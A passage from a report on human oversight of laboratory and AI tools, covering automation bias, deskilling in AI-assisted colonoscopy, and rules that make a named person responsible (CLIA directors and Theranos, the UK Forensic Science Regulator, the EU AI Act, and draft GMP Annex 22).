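The false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to the ranking, because some of these errors occurred when the true match was lower in the same list. That argument is not conclusive, because the search system puts the most similar prints at the top. An examiner is therefore most likely to meet a convincing look-alike there, whether or not the true match is further down. In a second experiment, with new prints, the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that position no longer reflected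 similarity. False identifications still clustered at the top, but there were only 31 of them, and the analysis pooled the shuffled lists with the others.

### Planted errors in mammogram ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave reviewers an answer they could simply accept, whereas the ranking only influenced the fingerprint examiners, who still had to reach their own conclusions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

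The last column of this table is calculated on the assumption that the two measured rates apply to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions among those 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

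Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 28 out of 40, or 70%. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as the supposed AI, and the others did worse. Experience helped, but even the best group misjudged more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much the suggestions reduced accuracy, because these rates compare different mammograms and not the same ones read with and without help. The experiment predates today's AI systems, but that matters less than it would for a test of software, since the researchers were measuring people.

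Reviewers who accept a tool's error may have seen the problem and deferred to the tool, or they may never have seen it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that recorded readers' eye movements. When the AI wrongly reported no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time. This suggests many had stopped searching. A rule that encourages reviewers to speak up would do little to help those who have not looked for the problem.

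Miao and colleagues ran the closest comparable experiment in data analysis. Experts approved most of the reports by agents that had started from a stated belief. These experts were in a worse position to notice errors than a radiologist, who can see the scan.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also overturn results that were right. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 results, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches 9 of the 20, which is about the rate that the very experienced radiologists achieved against wrong suggestions. She also overturns 20 of the 980 correct results, or about 2%. The number of errors then rises from 20 to

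20 − 9 + 20 = 31

More generally, let e be the share of the tool's results that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct results that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes the tool.

| Wrong results per 1,000 before review | Wrong results she corrects | Correct results she overturns | Wrong results after review |
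|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 23 |
| 20 | 9 | 20 | 31 |
| 60 | 27 | 19 | 52 |
| 100 | 45 | 18 | 73 |

The reviewer does more good than harm only when the tool gets more than about 43 of every 1,000 results wrong. If a laboratory buys a better tool but keeps its old review procedure, the review could therefore start making its results worse, even though everyone is as careful as before.

The calculation gives every error equal weight, though errors are rarely equally serious. A forensic laboratory might accept 20 lost leads to prevent 9 false matches. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's decision is final. If she could only flag a result for a repeat test, and the repeat always gave the right answer, the laboratory would rerun 29 samples and be left with 11 errors instead of 31. Limiting a reviewer to flagging results can therefore make her more useful, provided that the repeat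 test doesn't have the same fault as the original. Running a trace sample through Queensland's extraction robot a second time would probably have lost the DNA again.

### Detection rates after doctors had used AI

A reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors if the tool takes over the work that taught her to see them, though the sum treats that share as fixed. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

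*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 for a trial and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. The last row, for the assisted examinations, comes from Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*.

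| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in unassisted colonoscopies fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, and they detected eight cancers afterwards compared with six before. These numbers are small, though they suggest that the additional growths the doctors missed were mainly the less dangerous ones.

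### Objections to the colonoscopy study

Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors find less. He adds that new technology often changes how a clinic works in other ways, which the study did not measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the patients as other possible causes.

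Patients in the later period were a little younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower after the software arrived. They could not adjust for workload in the same way, because everyone's schedule changed when the software arrived.

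The table gives some support to Osmani's explanation. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Across all 1,382 later colonoscopies, the rate was 24.0%. A heavier workload would lower the later rates both with and without the software, while deskilling would lower both only if the software failed to make up for the skill doctors had lost. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

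Osmani also objects to the word "deskilling". He doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may instead have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer "skill reallocation". They suggest that a doctor who expects the software to find polyps may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this is harmful only if nobody maintains the ability to work without the software. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for properly designed trials.

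They also raised a problem with trials of the software, which measure its benefit against unassisted colonoscopies, often by the same doctors. If using the software makes those doctors worse without it, the trials overstate its benefit.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, published in June 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a different measure from the one in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they do not come from opposing research groups.

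The seven less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, but not between the patients, the odds of finding one were almost the same in the last phase as in the first. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the same three phases, so the software neither helped them nor left them noticeably worse. Three of the six improved and three declined.

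These results may be consistent with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, while the Norwegians worked without it only once it was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, which fits Osmani's idea of a changed habit. If the effect is a changed habit, endoscopists would recover once they know the software will not prompt them.

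The trial also had weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more would miss a decline in finding smaller ones, which may be where the Polish doctors' detection fell. The trial ran from 2021 to 2025, so doctors in training had time to improve with practice, which could hide some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the change in odds ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a lasting drop of 31% is unlikely but a smaller one is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline, but they note that improvement over time could have hidden deskilling there too.

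### What has been tried against automation bias

**Hiding the ranking.** A search system could list its fingerprint candidates in random order. Dror and Wertheim mention this but do not recommend it, because the ranking may help examiners more than it misleads them. Their later experiments partly tested the idea. In the second, examiners were more likely to miss a match in a shuffled list, with odds about 1.5 times as high as in an unshuffled one. In the third, shuffling made no difference. But the examiners had no reason to think the order was random, so they may have hurried through the lower places as usual. An openly unranked list might work better. Changing the range of the similarity scores had little direct effect on misses, but examiners in the second experiment missed fewer of the matches with high scores, so the scores may have had some influence.

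A reviewer who records her own conclusion before she sees the tool's answer cannot copy it. Psychologists class this as cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people think before they accept an answer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say that behavioural research suggests such techniques might help. The study they cite, by Kunar and Watson in 2023, found something slightly different, that stressing the fallibility of a detection aid improved cancer detection. The argument for judging first is still strong, because the practice also gives a laboratory a record of how often its people and its tool disagree. However, it takes as much labour as having no tool, and it cannot be used for complex DNA mixtures, where the analyst has no opinion to record.

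A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. The mammography results fit this. The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias, but given these findings, awareness is unlikely to be enough.

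**Explanations.** Tan also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The sum above shows why that can look like success. Suppose an explanation makes the reviewer more accepting, so that she catches 6 wrong results instead of 9 but overturns 10 correct ones instead of 20. Her total errors fall from 31 to 24, although she catches fewer of the tool's mistakes. According to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these.

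The fingerprint study shows that a laboratory can slip known samples into ordinary work without examiners noticing. Planting samples measures automation bias more than it reduces it, and a useful measurement needs many samples. If a reviewer catches 9 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about 26% to 66%. If she catches 45 of 100, the range narrows to about 36% to 55%. Someone also has to remove the planted results before they reach a report.

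**Practice without the tool.** Bainbridge advised running the process by hand from time to time, and van de Sande and colleagues' more recent letter proposes scheduled periods with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The separate records are clearly worthwhile, since a centre that tracked only its overall detection rate could not have noticed a change in unassisted work. The case for the scheduled periods is less clear, because the Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies with the software off and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the software did cause the fall, switching it off now and then is not enough, and doctors would probably also need feedback on what they had missed.

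### How far the experiments apply to routine work

Errors are far more common in experiments than in the output of a good tool. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 12 of 40 mammograms, while the tool in the calculation makes 1 error in 50 answers. After months of correct answers, a reviewer probably trusts her tool more than the radiologists trusted theirs after ten, so she may catch fewer errors than they did. But the mammograms were several years old and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, which may have made the radiologists less careful than usual.

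Volunteers in an experiment also risk little by disagreeing with a computer. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, commenting for the Science Media Centre, thinks that a doctor may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend having overruled it. EDPS makes a similar point about operators who fear that the system will later prove right. Experiments with volunteers don't measure this pressure, and telling reviewers about automation bias wouldn't remove it.

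Dror and Wertheim avoided some of these problems by testing examiners who believed they were doing casework. But they warn against treating their figures as error rates for the profession. Most searches in real work find no match, while about half of the lists in their experiment contained one. Their database also held only about 3,000 sets of prints, and a police search of tens of millions is much more likely to find a near-perfect look-alike. This happened after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when FBI examiners wrongly matched a print to an innocent man. Many laboratories also have a second examiner check an identification, but the experiment measured only the first examiner's decision.

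Experiments like Dratsch's differ from the real failures mainly in the kind of error. A radiologist who looks carefully at a mammogram can see that a suggested rating is wrong, because the evidence is in the image. The loss of DNA in Queensland and the false clusters in brain scans could not be seen in any single result, so even a reviewer who caught every planted error in such an experiment would have passed those results.

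## Rules that name a responsible person

Reviewing individual results misses a lot, so someone has to arrange tests on known samples, make sure staff can recognise a bad run, and stop the tool when it fails. Lawmakers in several fields have tried to ensure this happens by making a particular person responsible.

In the United States, federal law requires a qualified director for any laboratory that runs more than the simplest tests on patients. In England and Wales, every forensic provider must appoint a senior accountable individual. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires organisations to assign people to oversee certain AI systems. EU law on medicines requires a Qualified Person to certify each batch before sale. A draft annex to the manufacturing rules would add duties for factories that use AI.

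| Rules | Who is responsible | What that person must know | What they can stop | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical laboratories | The laboratory director | Medicine or laboratory science, with relevant experience | Any test or report | Loss of the laboratory's certificate and a two-year ban |
| Forensic science in England and Wales | A senior manager | Nothing technical | Any work in the unit, by deciding how to use its staff and money | A compliance notice or an injunction |
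| EU AI Act | People whom the user organisation chooses | What the system can and cannot do | Any output, or the system itself | A fine for the organisation |
| EU medicines manufacturing | The Qualified Person, and an expert in the process for each AI model | Pharmaceutical science, or the process | The release of a batch, or the approval of a model | Loss of the manufacturer's authorisation |

### The American laboratory director

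The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) cover laboratories that test human samples to diagnose or treat patients. For the most complex tests, the US regulation *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* (eCFR) makes the director responsible for the whole operation. The director may delegate tasks to other qualified people but remains responsible for seeing that they do the work properly.

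She must ensure that each method can give results good enough for patient care, and that staff have shown they can run it reliably before using it on patients. The laboratory must also take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends samples and compares the answers. She must make sure that the laboratory reports results only when the system is working properly, which gives her the authority to stop the use of any instrument there.

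Section 493.1443 sets the qualifications for a laboratory director. Broadly, the director must be a licensed doctor with laboratory training or experience, or a scientist with a doctorate and board certification. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) lists the requirements for other posts separately in its guide for inspectors. An inspector can therefore fault a laboratory for having an unqualified director as well as for problems with its instruments.

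Section 493.1253 requires a laboratory to check a new test before reporting patient results from it. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the test and the laboratory has not altered it, staff must show that they can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can measure. They must also check that the manufacturer's normal range suits their own patients. If the laboratory built or altered the test, it must establish all these figures itself, determine the smallest amount the test can detect, and identify the substances that interfere with it.

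The regulation does not specify the number of samples. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 samples with known answers on a test that gets one in ten wrong. The chance that all 20 come out right, and the bad test passes, is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The director is responsible for deciding whether 20 samples are enough, which is one reason for requiring her to be a scientist.

### Results that nobody looks at

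Many laboratories let software release routine results, a practice called autoverification. The director's duties implicitly allow it. She must state in writing whether a supervisor or director has to review results before the laboratory reports them, so she can decide that certain results need no review.

Suppose the software releases a potassium result if it lies between 3.0 and 6.0 millimoles per litre, differs by less than 1.0 from the patient's last result, and carries no warning from the instrument. If the instrument drifts and reads 0.5 too high, a patient whose true level is 3.2, which is too low, gets a result of 3.7. That is within the normal range of about 3.5 to 5.0, and it passes every rule.

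A technician reading the same report would probably pass it too. The software can do better if someone has set it to monitor the average. If patients' results typically vary by about 0.45 around the mean, the mean of 100 results varies by only about 0.045, so a drift of 0.5 is unmistakable. Control samples would also reveal the drift, provided the software stops releasing results when a control fails.

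Human oversight here consists mostly of choosing the rules, testing them on difficult cases and reviewing them after any change to the instrument. The regulation is unclear about how much the director must do. She must ensure that the system is working when results go out, but she may be at home when the software releases them, and no provision in the list specifies how often someone must retest the release rules.

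### Three directors at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its own machine, the Edison, ran some of them. The company always had a laboratory director, as CLIA required.

Adam Rosendorff, a pathologist, held the post when the company began testing the public in 2013. He testified at Holmes's fraud trial in 2021 that before the launch he had warned her the laboratory was not ready and had asked for a delay. The launch went ahead, and he left in late 2014. Like the Project 13 scientists in Queensland, he had the knowledge to judge the tool but could not stop it, although in his case the law made him responsible.

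Sunil Dhawan, a dermatologist, then became director. He testified that he had visited the laboratory only twice and had spent a few hours on the work in his first months. He had the legal power to stop the Edison but too little contact with the laboratory to know that he should.

Federal inspectors visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in late 2015. In January 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wrote to the company that the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". One of the conditions the laboratory had failed requires a qualified director who actually manages the laboratory. CMS later moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate and to bar Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, from owning or operating a laboratory for two years. In a 2017 settlement CMS withdrew the revocation, and Theranos agreed to stay out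 of clinical testing for two years.

A third director, Kingshuk Das, examined the records after the inspection and concluded that the Edison had not been fit for use on patients. The company voided all the Edison's results from 2014 and 2015. Das used the same legal authority his predecessors had held, but by then regulators were demanding answers, and the company needed a director who would provide them.

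A 2023 amendment made the rules stricter about absent directors. A director must now be on site at least once every six months, with at least four months between visits, and document what she did there. This would have forced Dhawan to produce some record of his work. But two visits a year is a low standard, and a director may run up to five laboratories.

Rosendorff's problem is harder to fix. Section 493.1445 gives a director many duties but does not cover what happens when the owner overrules her. An owner who replaces a difficult director with a compliant one still meets the requirement to have a director.

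### The senior accountable individual

The regulator for England and Wales requires a more senior person to be responsible. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 created a statutory office with power to issue a binding code. The current version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force on 2 October 2025. It requires any unit with two or more practitioners to appoint a senior accountable individual at the level of a director, partner, board member or chief police officer. A practitioner who works alone holds the post.

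This person is accountable for the unit's compliance and for the risk that poor work will damage an investigation or trial. She must have the authority to make decisions and spend money on quality problems. The unit sends her name to the Regulator and reports any change within 30 days, and she must endorse a written statement of her responsibilities. In Queensland, nobody could find a signature approving the extraction robot. An English laboratory would at least have the responsible person's name on file, as Queensland now does with its statutory Director.

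The code's section on this post does not require its holder to understand any forensic method. A chief officer of police who has never worked in a laboratory can stop a tool but depends on others to tell her when. The practitioners understand the methods, but the code gives them a different duty. They must declare in every report whether the work complied with the code, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice*.

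The Forensic Science Regulator's older guidance, *Forensic science providers*, describes a document meant to connect the two. When a unit finishes validating a method, someone signs a statement of at most two pages on what the method can and cannot do. A senior manager could read it in five minutes. But a misleading abstract caused much of the harm in Queensland, and a two-page summary can mislead in the same way unless the person who signs it has read the data.

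The code also requires a unit to tell the Regulator about faulty work that could affect a case, including any method found to give wrong results. This would clearly cover a robot that lost most of the DNA in its samples. The unit must report the fault as soon as it is confirmed, without waiting for a long review.

### An error the unit reported itself

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) describes how this worked in one case. In October 2024 Key Forensic Services, a private laboratory, told the Regulator about a mistake in its tests for drugs in drivers' blood. Staff had used the same batch of reference material to calibrate the instrument and to check it.

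The calibration material and the control have to come from separate batches because the control is supposed to test the calibration. Suppose a batch labeled as containing 10 units of a drug really contains 8. An instrument calibrated with it will read 8 as 10, so every driver's result will be 25% too high. A control from the same batch will also read 10, so the check will pass. A control from a sound batch will read 12.5 and expose the error.

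The laboratory had made no such error with the strength of the material, and an independent review found that no case result was invalid. The Regulator then changed the code. For this kind of test, laboratories must now use material from different manufacturers or, if they can't, from different lots.

### What the Regulator does when units do not comply

If the Regulator believes that a unit's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or trial, he can demand information, issue a compliance notice or ask a court for an injunction. A notice can prohibit the activity, and the unit must disclose the notice in its cases, so defence lawyers will learn of it. This could be a severe penalty, but by July 2025 the Regulator had not issued a compliance notice. He received more than a hundred referrals a year and settled most of those within his remit by discussion.

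This approach can take patience, as when an analyst estimates a car's speed from video. The analyst measures how far the car moves between two frames and divides by the time. If it travels 10 metres in 18 frames, and the camera records 25 frames a second, the time is 0.72 seconds and the speed is about 31 miles an hour. If the camera actually recorded 20 frames a second, the speed was about 25. The analyst also has to choose which pixels mark the car's position, often using several software packages.

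The code has required accreditation for this work since October 2023. In August 2024 the Regulator warned the courts that no organisation had it, and listed unvalidated methods, unclear uncertainty and too little checking among the risks. Police forces improved their documentation and began validation studies, and the Regulator took no enforcement action. Stopping the work would have removed evidence from serious collision cases, but continuing it meant that courts, though warned, relied on methods whose accuracy nobody had fully established.

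Courts can admit evidence that does not comply with the code. Under section 4 of the 2021 Act, breaking the code does not by itself make anyone liable, but a court can take the breach into account. The CPS's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code* advises prosecutors not to reject evidence merely because it does not comply.

The Regulator also has limited resources. In the 2024–25 financial year he had nine staff and a budget of about £945,000. In February 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making* warned that one company, Eurofins, supplied more than 80% of external forensic services, and that the Regulator might be unwilling to punish a company with a near-monopoly. A notice that closed the main supplier's DNA laboratory would stop most of the country's DNA testing.

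The code does not cover some activities. One is case review, in which an independent expert, often working for the defence, examines another laboratory's findings. The annual report notes that nobody has to assess these reviewers' competence and that many are sole traders in a fragile market. The Regulator fears that regulation could drive them out, leaving fewer people to check the regulated laboratories. Approved drug-testing devices are also exempt, but the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator’s notification 02-2026* (2026) opened a consultation in September on introducing rules for them.

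### British rules on AI in forensic work

While he was Forensic Science Regulator, Pugh (2024) asked in *Using AI in forensic science* whether practitioners who use AI are in control, whether anyone can validate it, and whether an expert's opinion might become entirely the product of a machine. These are the right questions, but his office has published little in reply. In December 2025, the Regulator's *Newsletter Number 7* (2025) listed the office's publications since March, and none had AI in the title.

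The general rules still apply to AI tools used in regulated work. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance on interpreting results, says that only practitioners authorised by or on behalf of the senior accountable individual should give opinions in evidence. They should base those opinions on validated methods and explain their reasoning so that lawyers and juries can follow it. An examiner who simply adopted an AI system's opinion would struggle to do this, but the guidance leaves her to work out how much of the system she must be able to explain.

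Other bodies have moved faster. In October 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements (Thorne, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026). The same month, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that experts declare any use of AI in preparing their reports (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). That recommendation does not cover criminal trials, where most forensic evidence is used.

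The government has proposed a new body to oversee police use of biometrics and facial recognition, and that body would probably take over the Regulator's role.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides the work between the company that makes a high-risk AI system, the provider, and the organisation that uses it, the deployer. Under Article 14 the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

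- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

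The Act gives the fullest account of what an overseer needs of the four sets of rules, and it comes close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The first and third abilities correspond to epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. But the deployer need not send the overseer's name to any regulator, and the fines for breaking Article 26, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, fall on the organisation. The Act also does not directly address time. An overseer with 88 unread analyses could formally have all five abilities but lack the time to use them, unless "support" includes enough hours.

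The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" is the most open to interpretation. A hospital could take it to mean a morning's training for every radiologist, or a course that covers how the CT software's makers chose its threshold. Technical standards should eventually give more detail, but they are behind schedule.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate, so the rule may be weakest where a false match can lead to an arrest.

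### Which laboratories the Act covers

Kimberly Remillard, a regulatory manager at the instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, said in an interview for *Can Regulated Labs Trust AI?* (Strachan, 2026) that the Act classes most AI applications in laboratories as high-risk. That seems too broad. The Act has two routes to the high-risk category. The first covers AI in products that need outside approval under certain EU safety laws, which in the 2024 text include those on medical devices and diagnostic tests. The second covers listed uses such as recruitment, border control and policing. A program that reads patients' scans will usually qualify by the first route, but one that fits X-ray spectra of a catalyst qualifies by neither.

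Forensic software is harder to classify under the Act. The list of police uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence, but STRmix calculates how strongly a DNA profile supports a hypothesis, which may not be the same thing. It is also debatable whether STRmix is an AI system under the Act, whose definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output and excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. STRmix searches for likely explanations of a profile but follows formulas that its developers wrote.

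Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, from the Act if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The A-Lab's software and Dr. XAS would be exempt if they were used in Europe. The exemption does not cover a general model such as Opus, which was not built only for research, but using it to analyse stock prices is not a high-risk use. The Act does not require anyone to oversee the analysis in either case.

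The exemption depends on a system's purpose, which can change. If a university builds a tumour classifier for a study and its hospital later uses it to choose treatments, research is no longer its "sole purpose" and the full duties should apply. The case is less clear if researchers publish the classifier's results and doctors change their treatments because of them. The exemption expressly includes the system's output, so the Act would probably not apply to the researchers.

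None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the date for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 26 does not require a hospital to assign trained overseers to its CT software, though good practice, its own policies or other laws may call for them.

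### Annex 22 and the drug factory

Drug makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of detailed rules that inspectors enforce. Directive 2001/83/EC also requires each manufacturer to have a Qualified Person, who certifies that every batch meets the rules before it goes on sale. Article 49 requires this person to have a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and practical experience in the industry. The Qualified Person can therefore refuse a batch and must know enough to justify doing so.

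In July 2025 the European Commission proposed an annex on AI, which the EU medicines agency's inspectors had drafted with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, limits which models a factory may use where an error could directly affect patients, product quality or data. The model must be static, meaning it does not keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from these uses.

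A static model is easier to oversee because the tests done before launch still apply to it. If it kept learning, the validation would be out of date within weeks. The case for determinism is weaker. The A-Lab's network and STRmix both rely on randomness, so neither would strictly qualify as deterministic, although users can learn something about uncertainty from that randomness. Repeatable answers make faults easier to find, as they did with FSL, but they can still be wrong.

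The draft is stronger on testing. Before testing starts, an expert in the process must take responsibility for a detailed description of the intended use, including rare variations in the input. The expert must also set a pass mark at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Queensland's robot would have failed that requirement. Staff who have seen the test data may help train the model only if they work alongside a colleague who has not seen it. Testers should also review which features drove the model's decisions, which could catch a classifier that responds to a scanner's mark.

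Meeting the pass mark can take many samples. Suppose human inspectors find 92% of defective vials, and a model finds 95 of 100 in a test. The model's true rate could be from about 89% to 98%, so it might be worse than the inspectors. If it found 950 of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 93.5% to 96.3%, and the company could be fairly confident that the model is at least as good. The draft also calls for adequate numbers for each subgroup, such as each type of defect. If the model found 19 of 20 vials with one type of defect, the range would be about 75% to nearly 100%.

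Under the draft, a company can reduce the testing if a human operator makes the final decision, but it should then monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process, and it may have to review every output. This is unusually realistic about human oversight, because it treats the operator as a part of the system that can also fail. But reducing the testing is only safe if someone measures how often the operator catches the model's mistakes. If the model misses 10% of defective vials and the operator catches 45% of those, the rate experienced radiologists achieved in Dratsch's experiment, 5.5% of all defective vials still get through.

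### Who carries the duty, and when

The draft leaves responsibility with the manufacturer, which it calls the "regulated user". Even if a supplier trained and tested the model, the manufacturer must have the documentation and review it. An article by Kivo, which sells AI compliance software, says the model's vendor is responsible for GMP compliance (KQ2's *When an AI agent runs the analysis, who signs the record?* (2026)), but nothing in the draft supports that.

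The draft is less clear about individuals. It gives the process expert specific tasks but does not mention the Qualified Person. If a model wrongly passes a batch, she will have certified it on evidence that she did not produce and may not be able to question. The draft doesn't say whether she should see the model's test results before certifying a batch.

Its status is also unsettled. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Many comments asked regulators to set rules according to risk rather than ban particular technologies (GMP Publishing, *European GMP regulations*, 2026). EMA called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July to reconsider the limits on generative and adaptive models (GMP Publishing, *Annex 22*). IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, found no adopted version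 in August. For now, factories rely on Annex 11, the rules on computerised systems, which regulators last substantially revised in 2011 (European Pharmaceutical Review).

The US FDA has applied a rule that does not mention AI to documents drafted by AI. Kivo's article describes a warning letter that the agency sent in April 2026 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to draft drug specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing them. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents. Purolea had also skipped a required validation step, and explained that the agent's output had never indicated the step was necessary.

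## Where in an organisation oversight should sit

An academic group that measures cells under a microscope usually has no statutory director, Qualified Person or regulator to tell it who should oversee its software. Even where the law names someone, that person can't validate every tool and read every result, so the laboratory has to divide the work. Oversight could sit with the practitioner, the specialist who runs the method, the head of the laboratory, a separate quality or AI unit, the supplier, or outsiders such as regulators, journals and funders.

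### The practitioner and the specialist

The best argument for giving oversight to the practitioner is that she has the sample. She may know that a slide dried out overnight or that a swab came off a muddy boot, and the software can't tell this from an image or a reading. She can also act before the result leaves the laboratory. Anyone who checks later will probably read only some of the results, and the EDPS warns that by then a wrong result may already have done harm.

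The experiments on reviewers are evidence against relying on the practitioner for oversight, because they show how often people in that position accept a wrong answer. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the task itself is close to unreasonable. He repeats Bainbridge's point that people are asked to check a machine that outperforms them, and adds that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. But he is writing about government, where officials often cannot find out at the time whether a prediction about a person is right. A laboratory can usually repeat a test or try another method, so a practitioner who only suspects an error can still check.

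The specialist is whoever set up the method and trains the others. She knows what the method assumes, which would have been enough to expose the A-Lab's mistake over Mg₃NiO₄. But she has often chosen the tool herself, so a fault in it reflects badly on her. The A-Lab's researchers were specialists, and so were the developers who testified for their own DNA software. She may also be the only person who understands the method, so the laboratory would lose its oversight if she left.

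### The director and the quality unit

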